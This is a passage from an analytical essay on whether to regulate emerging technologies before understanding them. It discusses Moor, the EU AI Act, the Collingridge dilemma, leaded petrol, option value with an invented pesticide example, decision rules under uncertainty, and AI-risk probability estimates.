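*Ethics Readiness of Technology* proposes another solution, which is to match the method to how mature the technology is. Bioethics never had this difficulty to the same degree. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* points out that the things bioethics studied had existed for a long time when the field began in earnest in the 1960s.

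### Policy vacuums and conceptual muddles

The American philosopher James Moor was worried about technologies that had already arrived. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), he wrote that computers give people new choices, often with no policy for how to make them. He called this a "policy vacuum". Moor thought that applying an ordinary ethical theory usually fails to fill it, because people lack the concepts as well as the policy.

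Moor's example was a policy to protect computer programs, which depends on what a program is. If it is the expression of an idea, like a novel, copyright would traditionally protect it. If it is a process, like a method for curing rubber, a patent would. If it is only an idea, nobody owns it. A program also exists in a form that programmers can read and a form that machines can run, and it is unclear whether one is a copy of the other. Moor added that the answers to such questions partly determine the facts. Until people settle what counts as the same program, there may be no fact about whether a rival has copied it.

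Moor concluded that people must answer these questions to make a useful policy. Brey (2000) stresses that many of them are descriptive. For example, "What is a computer program?" is a question about what something is, and people have to address it before asking what to do.

The history of software fits this view poorly. The United States Congress wrote computer programs into copyright law in 1980, five years before Moor's article, and left courts to work out much of what that meant. They were still doing so in 2021, when the Supreme Court decided whether Google had been entitled to copy part of the Java programming platform. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered the material and ruled that the copying was fair use, which gave programmers usable guidance while the conceptual question stayed open. A defender of Moor could reply that the litigation went on so long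 because Congress legislated before the concepts were clear. That may be true, but many of the disputes were about techniques that hardly anyone had thought of in 1980, and more analysis beforehand might not have prevented them.

Moor's examples also suggest that some muddles only appear once people use a technology. For years officials had asked how efficiently computers could count votes. In the 1984 American presidential election, television networks used computers to project the winner while people were still voting in more than half the states. The question then became what makes an election fair if some voters know the result before they vote. Philosophers could hardly have settled that before fast projections existed.

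Moor seems to have seen the difficulty. Even in 1985 he denied that computer ethics was a fixed set of rules, and he thought that comparing possible policies helps people discover what they value. In *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2005) he went further and argued that ethics has to be a continuing activity, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of a technology at the start. He wanted ethicists to work with scientists and engineers while they develop it, and to revise their judgements as they learn. On this later view, policymaking can begin before the conceptual work is finished.

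### The categories of the EU's AI Act

Lawmakers have less freedom to revise than philosophers do. They must say in writing what a rule applies to, and they tend to describe the examples in front of them. Moor saw that this would be difficult with computers because they are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to do anything that can be described in terms of inputs, outputs and logical steps. Anyone who wrongly categorized computers as big calculators might adopt a bad policy of giving scientific work priority over word processing.

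The European Union's AI Act is a recent test. The version that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses and listed others as "high-risk", including screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and marking exams. The provider of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, document it and make human oversight possible.

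Assigning duties according to a system's intended use works better for a program built to screen job applicants than for a general-purpose model, which can both screen applicants and write poems. The model's developer might not intend any high-risk use. A small firm that turned the model into a recruitment tool would then take on most of the duties, even though it might know little about how the developer had trained the model or on what data.

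The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, noticed the gap fairly early. A Council draft from November 2021 contained an article on general-purpose systems, though it mostly exempted their developers. The Council agreed its position in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, and proposed extending some high-risk requirements to these systems. The European Parliament added its own duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models in the final negotiations that autumn. The negotiators reached a compromise in December, and the EU adopted the law in 2024.

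The final Act keeps the list of high-risk uses and adds separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must document the models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models have further duties, such as testing for serious risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a size threshold much like the one in the registration example. The Commission can change that number without a new law.

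Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. In late 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards setting out how companies could comply were not ready. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for listed uses to December 2027 and those for AI in already regulated products, such as machinery, to August 2028.

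Critics can fairly say that the Commission wrote the law too early. Its draft had no category for what soon became the most important kind of AI system, and negotiators settled the revised text under heavy political pressure. Companies that had prepared for the August 2026 deadline then saw it delayed by 16 months.

But the 2021 categories were more incomplete than wrong. Screening job applicants can ruin someone's prospects whichever model does it, and the list of uses survived. Lawmakers filled the gap during the three years it took to pass the law, so nobody ever had to obey the original draft. The postponement is also weaker evidence of bad categories than it may appear, because the main thing missing in 2026 was detail on how to comply. Standards bodies might not have started work on that detail without a law that called for it.

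It is less clear that the EU can correct a mistaken category once an industry has organised itself to comply with it. Lawmakers added the provisions on general-purpose models before the Act was adopted, when changing the text was comparatively easy. The 2026 amendments changed the Act after it was in force, but they mainly delayed duties and left the basic classification of systems alone.

### Which claims the arguments support

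Nordmann's argument supports the evidence claim, that guidance needs good evidence of a technology's effects. He adds that when a technology does not exist yet, people also need evidence that it will. Advocates of "evidence-based" AI policy make a similar demand. Nordmann's argument gives little support to the mechanism claim, because although he sometimes uses theory to show that a promise is empty, he does not require a theory before people respond to harms they can already observe.

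Moor's argument is closer to the belief claim. Someone who recommends a rule about computer programs must have some idea of what a program is, or it is unclear what they are recommending. A working definition may be enough, as it was for Congress in 1980.

The AI Act also supports the evidence claim, at least for duties that depend on who builds a system and who can comply. In 2021 the drafters lacked evidence of how the industry would be organised. Even a complete theory of how language models work would not have let them predict that thousands of firms would soon build their products on a handful of models.

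## Why not wait until the technology is understood?

The European Commission could have waited for general-purpose models to appear before it proposed a law on AI. If it had begun in early 2023 and the negotiations had again taken three years, the EU would have adopted its AI Act in 2026 instead of 2024. The first draft would probably have had better categories, but Europeans would have gone about two more years without the law. People who oppose waiting argue that any delay similarly leaves people without rules for longer. They add that people can learn some things about a technology only by using it, and that by the time they do, it may be too expensive to change.

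### Learning from use

In *The Environment and Disease*, a January 1965 lecture, the British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill described cancer deaths among nickel refiners in South Wales. Of about 1,000 workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, compared with one expected from national death rates. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, a disease so rare that less than one death was expected. The extra deaths were all among men who worked in the chemical processes. Researchers knew about the hazard only from the workers' deaths. In 1962 nobody had yet identified the substance responsible, and until shortly before then animal experiments had given no clue.

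The operators happened to change the refinery in 1923, long before anyone suspected a special danger. Hill reported no nasal cancer among the men who started there after that year. If the operators had kept the old arrangements until someone identified the substance, they would presumably have exposed new workers to it for at least another 39 years. The case also counts against the mechanism claim, since Hill thought the statistics alone proved a grave hazard.

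People can learn some things about a technology without using it. Holst and Frølich, for example, learned a lot about scurvy from guinea pigs. But some effects depend on scale or on how people behave, and these are hard to find in a laboratory. One car in a town doesn't produce smog. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the general point that effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into their social and economic life.

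### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Birmingham, described the resulting bind in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, puts it in the form of an explicit argument. With Collingridge's starting point added, it goes roughly like this:

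1. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about the effects and be able to change the technology.
2. While the technology is young, they can change it, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so.
3. By the time they know the effects, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.
4. So attempts to control the technology tend to fail, whether people make them early or late.

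One of Collingridge's examples was the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted what cars would do to the air, oil reserves or social life. Today the effects are obvious and the car is very hard to change. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI.

Collingridge called lock-in "entrenchment" and thought it happened mainly because technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. He also saw how planners can entrench a technology when they are only trying to be careful. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* summarises his account of energy planning, which he called the "hedging circle".

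Planners do not know how much electricity people will want in ten or fifteen years. They worry most about a shortage, so they forecast on the high side and order large central power stations to match. When the stations open, there is plenty of electricity. Consumers adjust to it, perhaps by installing electric heating, and demand rises towards the forecast. The planners conclude that they were right to build. Homes and factories now rely more on electricity, so a shortage would do more damage, and the planners have even more reason to forecast on the high side next time.

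Using a technology does not always teach people what they need to know about it. An electricity planner who counts only failing to meet the forecast as a mistake will think that small local plants or better insulation are risky. Experience may not correct him, because the forecast helped create the demand that seems to confirm it, and he cannot tell from the figures how much electricity people would have used if he had built less.

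### Decisions that people can correct

Genus and Stirling complain that researchers often cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of Collingridge's work, including his answer to it. He thought that attempts to predict a new technology's effects were hopeless, and looked instead for "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones that are easy to correct. A decision is corrigible if people can find and fix a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little harm.

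Suppose, using invented figures, that a utility expects demand to grow by 1,000 megawatts. It can order one large station, which costs £1 billion and takes ten years to build, or add up to ten 100-megawatt stations, which cost £130 million and take two years each. If demand grows as expected, the small stations cost £300 million more. If demand grows by only 300 megawatts, the utility can stop after three small stations, having spent £390 million. Had it ordered the large station, it would have spent the full £1 billion, or cancelled partway and lost what it had already spent.

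Collingridge accepted that flexibility usually costs extra. He also listed signs of inflexibility that people can look for before building: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, the American space shuttle, system-built tower blocks and large irrigation schemes in developing countries.

The same test can apply to rules. A law that requires developers to register large AI systems is fairly easy to correct if it expires after five years unless legislators renew it, and if officials record whether the register has helped them notice dangers. It becomes harder to correct once many consultants depend on it for their income.

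Croy objects that Collingridge's answer depends on the predictions he had given up. The utility can't tell whether flexibility is worth an extra £300 million without some idea of how likely demand is to fall short. Likewise, nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy adds that some mistakes are too trivial or too rare to be worth guarding against. He also argues that a less flexible approach may be just as reasonable when a problem is urgent, such as finding a cure for AIDS.

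Collingridge's partial reply was that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. This seems right when they are only comparing two options, since a station that takes ten years to build will clearly be slow to correct. But Croy is right that they need a forecast to decide how much flexibility is worth. His more modest recommendation is that when people know too little to choose one line of development, they should pursue several and make sure some are easy to correct.

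### Leaded petrol

Collingridge also studied leaded petrol, whose history is a good test of the dilemma. In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stops petrol engines from knocking, which happens when some of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Refinery workers heavily exposed to the compound went insane. According to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, Alice Hamilton of Harvard, an expert on lead poisoning, and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson insisted that introducing it on a large scale would be a catastrophic mistake. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* records Henderson's warning to a conference that lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious diseases, and that conditions would get worse very gradually. The United States chose leaded petrol in 1925 despite these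 warnings.

So some experts did foresee the harm while the technology was young, which Collingridge's argument seems to rule out. Croy makes a related point: people in 1990 couldn't predict everything that would follow from the electric car, but they could predict much more than people in 1908 could about the car. Early knowledge is usually partial, and people have to decide whether it is enough to act on.

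In 1925 General Motors and its partners, who had the most to lose from a ban, defended their lead additive partly by claiming that no other additive would stop engine knock. Robert Kehoe, a scientist who worked for the industry, then became the leading authority on lead in the environment, so officials who waited for better science in the 1930s were relying largely on his research. His findings came to determine a limit for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge saw a wider danger in a few experts dominating a field, which has become known as the "Kehoe" problem.

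Meanwhile leaded petrol became entrenched. A fuel's octane number measures its resistance to knocking. An engine that compresses its fuel more gets more work out of it but needs a higher octane number. *A Historical Analysis of the Co-evolution of Gasoline Octane Number* traces this link in American cars from 1925 onwards. Once drivers owned engines that needed high-octane petrol, refiners could not simply leave out the lead that raised the octane number.

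Refiners changed an entrenched technology when they cut the lead in British petrol, and they did so without asking drivers to replace their cars. In Hansard (1979), the official record of the British Parliament, an energy minister said that the octane numbers in the British standard for petrol had not changed, so engines were as efficient as before. He did not say whether refineries needed more crude oil to make such petrol, although the questioner had raised this.

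Britain ended general sales of leaded petrol in 2000, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, which was 96 years after the American decision. This history shows that an entrenched technology can be controlled, but it is broadly consistent with Collingridge's usual, weaker claim that control becomes "costly and slow".

### When the technology changes people's values

Even an accurate forecast of a technology's effects may leave people unsure what to do, because the standards by which they judge those effects may change. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, examine this problem by studying how people expressed new meanings of privacy in online discussions of Google Glass. These glasses had a camera and a small screen, and Google began selling them to selected users in 2013. For example, someone who had thought of privacy as keeping his medical records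 secret might start to think of it as being able to sit in a café without a stranger filming him.

This makes the dilemma worse, because early judgments rest on values that the technology may later change, while waiting means judging it by values it has helped to form. Deciding how to handle a technology requires values as well as a forecast of its effects, and here the values are uncertain too. Kudina and Verbeek recommend modest anticipation based on what people say as they first encounter the technology. That is a sensible way to learn from limited use, but Google stopped selling the original Google Glass to consumers in 2015. The discussions show how people reacted to an unfamiliar device, but we don't know whether they would have felt the same after ten years of wearing it.

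### The cost of being wrong

If people must often act on partial knowledge, they need some way to decide how much is enough. The American philosopher Richard Rudner addressed a version of this problem in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Philosophers now call his reasoning the "argument from inductive risk", and Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, sets it out in steps that amount to this:

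1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so to accept one, a scientist must decide that it is probable enough.
3. How probable is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement.
4. So making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We should want much better evidence for the first, because people may die if we are wrong about it. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had even thought of the problem in this way.

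One objection is that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to act on it. Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists neither accept nor reject hypotheses, because the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions and no single probability threshold suits all of them. Rudner had tried to answer this objection in advance by saying that a scientist who reports a hypothesis's probability thereby accepts another hypothesis, that the probability has that value. This is not very convincing, since someone can hold a view about how likely rain is without first deciding to accept a hypothesis about that view. *Epistemic Virtues* also denies that Rudner established the claim in his title.

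His conclusion is easier to defend for scientists who advise governments. Steele revives it for them in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. An adviser may have only a vague idea of how probable something is, but she still has to give the minister a definite word or number. Whether she rounds "fairly likely" up or down may reasonably depend on which misunderstanding would do more harm. If she also recommends a measure, she has to judge that the evidence is good enough to justify it, whether or not pure science requires such judgments.

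Hill would have disagreed with Rudner about the science. In his view, scientists should judge the evidence on its merits, and their verdict should be "utterly independent of what hangs upon it". But he thought that people who have to act will need more evidence for some measures than for others, and he gave examples at three levels:

- On relatively slight evidence, we might restrict a drug for morning sickness in pregnancy. If the drug is in fact harmless, the restriction does no great damage.
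- On fair evidence, we might replace an oil that probably causes cancer in one kind of workplace. If we are wrong, the injustice is not too great.
- We should need very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they dislike at home, or stop smoking the cigarettes and eating the fats and sugar they enjoy.

In *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, Phillips and Goodman (2004) regret that epidemiologists have largely overlooked this advice. Epidemiologists cite the lecture almost entirely for its nine considerations for telling causes from correlations, and often treat these as a checklist, though Hill said that no set of rules could settle whether one thing causes another.

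In both Hill's examples and Rudner's, doubt about a drug's safety is a reason to withhold or restrict it. The examples seem to conflict because Rudner's call for strong evidence and Hill's for only slight evidence, but the evidence is for different claims. Rudner's scientist needs strong evidence that the drug is safe before anyone takes it, while Hill's official needs only slight evidence that it is harmful before restricting it.

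Hill's examples compare the harm of acting wrongly in different cases, but he says little about the harm of waiting wrongly. By his own figures, cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, so every year of delay did serious harm. He could still ask for very strong evidence before making people give up smoking, because he gave weight to their choices, and by 1965 he had such evidence. For a newer hazard, people would have to weigh the two harms against each other, which is a matter for decision theory.

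### The choice of measure

The case against waiting is a reason to consider acting early, but it does not show that any particular early action is better than none. In 1925, for instance, Hamilton and Henderson were right about lead, but the effects of a ban would have depended on what refiners used instead. They might have used alcohol, or they might have used benzene, which raises octane but also causes leukaemia. A ban would probably still have been the better choice, given what lead did to children's brains, but no one could have known that from the warnings about lead without also comparing the substitutes.

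A later case tests Hill's example of the morning-sickness drug. In 1983 the American manufacturer of Bendectin, a widely used remedy, withdrew it after many lawsuits claimed that it caused birth defects. Most studies had found no such effect. Hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy then rose in the United States and Canada, and in 2013 American regulators approved a pill with the same two ingredients. Restricting such a drug on slight evidence may still be right when the alternative could be another thalidomide, the sedative that had caused thousands of birth defects a few years before Hill's lecture. But when the drug turns out to be harmless, restricting it still leaves women with severe nausea worse off.

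## When is it rational to act before learning more?

Hill said how strong the evidence should be to justify different measures, but not how to weigh the harm of acting too early against the harm of acting too late. Economists have a method for weighing these harms when people expect to learn more later, and it requires only a few numbers.

### An invented pesticide

Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide. (All the figures are invented.) There is a 20 percent chance that the pesticide is harmful, in which case using it indefinitely would do £100 million of damage. A ban would cost farmers £3 million over the next five years and another £7 million after that. After five years, scientists will find out whether the pesticide is harmful. The government can ban it then, but if farmers have been using it until that point, a share L of the £100 million of damage will be beyond repair because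 residues stay in the soil.

The government has four main policies to choose from, with costs in millions of pounds:

| Policy | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Temporary ban, lifted if harmless | 3 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Waiting, then a ban if harmful | 0 | 100L + 7 | 20L + 1.4 |
| No ban ever | 0 | 100 | 20 |

A policy's expected cost is the sum of its costs in each case, weighted by the probability of that case. The temporary ban costs 3 whatever happens and another 7 with a probability of 0.2, so its expected cost is 4.4. Waiting costs nothing if the pesticide is harmless. If it is harmful, waiting costs the locked-in damage plus the later ban, so the expected cost is 0.2 × (100L + 7). That is 3.4 if L is 0.1 and 13.4 if L is 0.6. The government should therefore wait if L is 0.1 and impose a temporary ban if L is 0.6. The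 better policy changes at L = 0.15, where both have an expected cost of 4.4.

Both policies end in the same ban if the pesticide is harmful, so the later £7 million makes no difference to the choice between them. The government should ban the pesticide at once if

cost of the early ban < probability of harm × L × total harm.

The choice does not require an exact probability of harm. At L = 0.6 the temporary ban is better than waiting whenever that probability is above 5 percent, so a scientist who puts it at 10 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent can agree on the ban. At L = 0.1 the threshold is 30 percent, so the first scientist would recommend waiting and the second would recommend the ban. How much people must learn about a hazard before they act therefore depends partly on how much of the damage they could still prevent later.

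### What information is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if one learns something before making it. Suppose L is 0.6 and scientists will never find out whether the pesticide is harmful. The cheapest policy is then a permanent ban, which costs £10 million. If they will find out after five years, the government can expect to pay £4.4 million, so their research is worth £5.6 million. If they could find out before the government decides, the government would ban the pesticide only if it were harmful, at an expected cost of £2 million. Getting the answer five years sooner is therefore worth another £2.4 million.

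Information that can't change the decision is worth nothing by this measure. At L = 0.6, a quick study that could only move the probability of harm to 15 or 25 percent would not be worth paying for, however well it was done, because the government would choose the temporary ban either way.

The idea of option value comes from work on wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop such land when development would be irreversible and people might later learn how valuable the land was in its natural state. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

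Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain the concept through a decision-maker who ignores the chance to learn. Suppose using the pesticide cannot be undone, so L is 1, and the probability of harm is only 8 percent. An official who forgets about the research permits the pesticide, because a permanent ban costs 10 and permitting has an expected cost of 8. But he could have banned it for five years and kept the ban only if the research went badly, at an expected cost of 3 + 0.08 × 7, or 3.56. The quasi-option value is the difference between the expected costs of the two bans, 10 − 3.56, or 6.44. Fisher and Hanemann treat it as a kind of tax on development. If the official adds 6.44 to the cost of permitting the pesticide, he will choose correctly even though he has forgotten about the research.

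In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) showed that this differs from the value of information. In the pesticide case the research is worth 4.44, because the official would have paid 8 without it and can expect to pay 3.56 with it.

People who say we should wait until we understand a technology may mean that we should put off using it or put off regulating it. For Arrow and Fisher, waiting means leaving the land alone, but in the pesticide example, the government waits by letting farmers use the pesticide. Option value supports whichever kind of waiting is easier to undo.

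That is often the ban, but bans can have lasting effects too. Suppose the manufacturer closes its factory during the temporary ban, so that farmers bear half of the later £7 million even if the pesticide turns out to be harmless. The expected cost of the temporary ban rises to 7.2, and waiting is the better policy up to L = 0.29. Irreversibility alone doesn't settle the matter either. Fisher and Hanemann point out that Arrow and Fisher claimed only that people should count lost flexibility as one of the costs of an irreversible action, not that they should avoid every such action.

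### When only use reveals the harm

In the example so far, scientists learn the truth about the pesticide whether or not farmers use it. Fisher and Hanemann call this "independent learning" and contrast it with "dependent learning", where people get the information only by going ahead. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Fisher and Hanemann think dependent learning is less common in environmental decisions, since biologists can study whether wild plants have medical uses without anyone clearing the land.

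The nickel refinery in Hill's lecture was a case of dependent learning, because researchers recognised the hazard only when workers died. Suppose the pesticide is like that. A temporary ban then produces no evidence, and after five years the government faces the same 20 percent chance of harm. Assume also that it cannot undo a release at that point. Permitting the pesticide would have an expected cost of 20, while keeping the ban would cost 7, so the government keeps the ban, for a total cost of 10. Waiting to regulate is now better for any L below 0.43. If L is 0.3, the government should ban the pesticide when laboratory tests can show whether it is harmful, and permit it when only use can show this.

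This is the best argument for learning from use, but Fisher and Hanemann stress that a lot depends on how much use it takes to get the information. Suppose L is 0.6 and the government permits the pesticide on a tenth of farms. Banning it on the other farms for five years costs 2.7. If the pesticide is harmful, the trial locks in damage of 6 and the later ban costs 7. With a 0.2 probability of harm, this adds 0.2 × 13, or 2.6, to the expected cost. The total is 5.3, compared with 10 for a permanent ban and 13.4 for letting every farmer use the pesticide. A small trial is clearly best here if it reveals the harm, but it might not if the harm appears only when use is widespread, as smog does.

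### Better science does not always mean more caution

The pesticide example also reduces the choice to banning the pesticide or not, and assumes that the government cares only about expected cost. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) modelled a society that chooses how much of a possibly toxic good to consume, and whose attitude to risk affects that choice. They asked whether a society that expects scientists to learn more about the damage should initially consume less than one that faces the same risk but expects to learn nothing more.

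They found that expecting better information has two opposing effects. A society that can adapt to what it learns expects to be better off, so it has less reason to make sacrifices now. But it will also react more strongly to what it learns, which makes its future exposure to the risk more variable, and a cautious society prepares for that by cutting back early.

Which effect is larger depends on the function v, which gives the value society gets from each level of consumption. Society's risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much it dislikes gambles. Its prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly it is inclined to save more when the future becomes riskier. When the risk is small, or the damage can take only two sizes, better information reduces early consumption if and only if P > 2A. A common form of v has a single parameter γ for risk aversion, with A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c at consumption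 c. For this form, the condition becomes γ < 1.

In one simulation by Gollier and colleagues, with γ = 0.5, early consumption fell from 10 when no information was coming to 4 in the most informative case. It fell below 2 when they also assumed that society could not remove the toxic stock once it had built up. With γ = 2, better information increased early consumption unless this irreversibility outweighed the effect. They note that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the data don't show which case we are in. Irreversibility favours caution in their model, but the prospect of better science may not justify earlier precautions.

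### Can precaution forbid itself?

Gollier and colleagues were looking for an economic basis for the precautionary principle. Under the best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

The principle rules out a bad excuse for inaction but doesn't require any particular action. A minister who refuses to ban the pesticide because nobody has proved it harmful violates the principle if an early ban would be worth its cost. She doesn't violate it if she refuses because L is only 0.1, since her reason is then that an early ban would cost more than it can be expected to save. Because the principle applies only to "cost-effective" measures, using it still requires most of the calculation, including L.

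Under stronger versions of the precautionary principle, nobody should introduce a technology until they have shown that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle forbids every course of action, including precaution, because every course carries risks. Banning a pesticide, for example, might lead farmers to use an older and more toxic one, which nobody has shown to be safe either. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

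Japan's response to the 2011 Fukushima accident suggests that a precaution can be dangerous. The country shut down its nuclear reactors, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that people used less heating as a result and that the extra deaths from cold outnumbered the deaths from the accident itself. The comparison leaves out the deaths that the shutdown might have prevented by averting a second accident, so it doesn't prove that the shutdown was a mistake.

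Sunstein's objection is strong against the precautionary principle as a general rule but weaker against the Rio version. He accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes, when people can identify the worst outcome but cannot assign it a probability. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, raise the more practical worry that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence and governments can use the principle to disguise protectionism.

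### Choosing without probabilities

Suppose now that nobody can defend a figure for the probability that the pesticide is harmful. Decision theorists have proposed methods that don't use one. In 1951 the American statistician Leonard Savage suggested comparing policies by regret, which is the difference between what a policy costs and what the best policy would have cost in the same circumstances. If the pesticide is harmless, the best policies cost nothing. If it is harmful, the best ones cost 10. At L = 0.6 the regrets are:

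| Policy | Regret if harmless | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Temporary ban | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Waiting | 0 | 57 | 57 |
| No ban ever | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Under minimax regret, the government chooses the temporary ban because its largest possible regret is smaller than that of any other policy. This assumes that scientists can still learn during the ban whether the technology is harmful. If the harm can be discovered only through use, the government cannot know when to lift the ban, and the permanent ban has the smallest maximum regret.

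A simpler rule, maximin, is to choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome. The permanent and temporary bans tie under this rule, because each costs £10 million at worst. This is odd, since the temporary ban is never more expensive and is £7 million cheaper if the pesticide is harmless. The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known objection to maximin in 1975. Someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, but he would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin he should take the dull job, which seems absurd.

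The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable under restricted conditions adapted from John Rawls. People must lack reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives with unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, since otherwise any imaginable disaster could justify any precaution. The example of the job in Chicago fails at least two of these conditions, because people know roughly how often planes crash and the traveller cares a lot about the better job. But people who use maximin still need some knowledge of likelihoods to decide which outcomes are realistic.

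Minimax regret has a stranger defect, which is that adding an option nobody intends to take can change the choice between the others. Suppose L is 0.1. The largest regret is 3 for the temporary ban and 7 for waiting, so the government should choose the ban. Then someone proposes subsidising the pesticide, which would bring a gain of 10 if it is harmless and a loss of 100 if it is harmful. Because the best possible result with a harmless pesticide is now a gain of 10, the largest regret rises to 13 for the ban and 10 for waiting. The government should now wait, although it has no intention of paying the subsidy and has learned nothing about the pesticide. Anyone who uses the method therefore needs a defensible list of options, because a lobbyist could change the result by adding a bad one.

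In this example, minimax regret and maximin both favour banning the pesticide more than expected cost does. With a 20 percent chance of harm, waiting has the lower expected cost if L is below 0.15. Under minimax regret, with the original four policies, the government waits only if L is below 0.06, and under maximin only if L is below 0.03. A government that drops the probabilities because it distrusts them still makes a choice that favours one side.

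### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making for cases with many more uncertainties. Analysts start with a policy that someone is considering and simulate how it would do in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the combinations of conditions in which it fails, change the policy to deal with those failures, and simulate it again. They want a policy that does acceptably well across most of the futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

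Lempert and his colleague David Groves applied this to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a dry, fast-growing part of southern California. The agency had a long-term plan, but nobody knew how climate change would affect local rainfall. In a 2010 paper, they reported that the plan would become very expensive if rainfall fell sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. Letting the agency add measures later if shortages seemed likely eliminated many of the high-cost outcomes. Expanding groundwater storage and water recycling sooner, while keeping the option to add measures later, eliminated even more.

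The result was useful because the agency could start on the recycling and storage without first settling what the climate would do. But the share of simulated futures in which a plan fails is not the probability that it will fail, since the analysts chose which futures to simulate. They also needed a model of the region's water supply and use. Hydrologists have long studied such systems, but for a technology that nobody has used yet, an equally detailed model might be mostly guesswork.

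People can still apply the idea informally. An essay on AI published by the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring reports of harmful incidents. Without a model, though, the claim that a policy would do no harm in any plausible future is itself a forecast, and people who disagree about AI may disagree about that too.

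### The dispute over AI risk probabilities

People disagree about whether to use probabilities at all when considering the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard such figures because nobody has a sound way of producing them.

They see two ways to give a probability a firm basis. One is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents. These events form a "reference class", and extinction by AI has no good one. People have suggested the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution, but neither is much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The other way is to calculate from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have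 observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Nobody has a comparable model for AI, so forecasters have to rely on their judgement.

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary a great deal. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with good records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and a quarter of them gave 12 percent or more. The forecasters' median was 0.38 percent.

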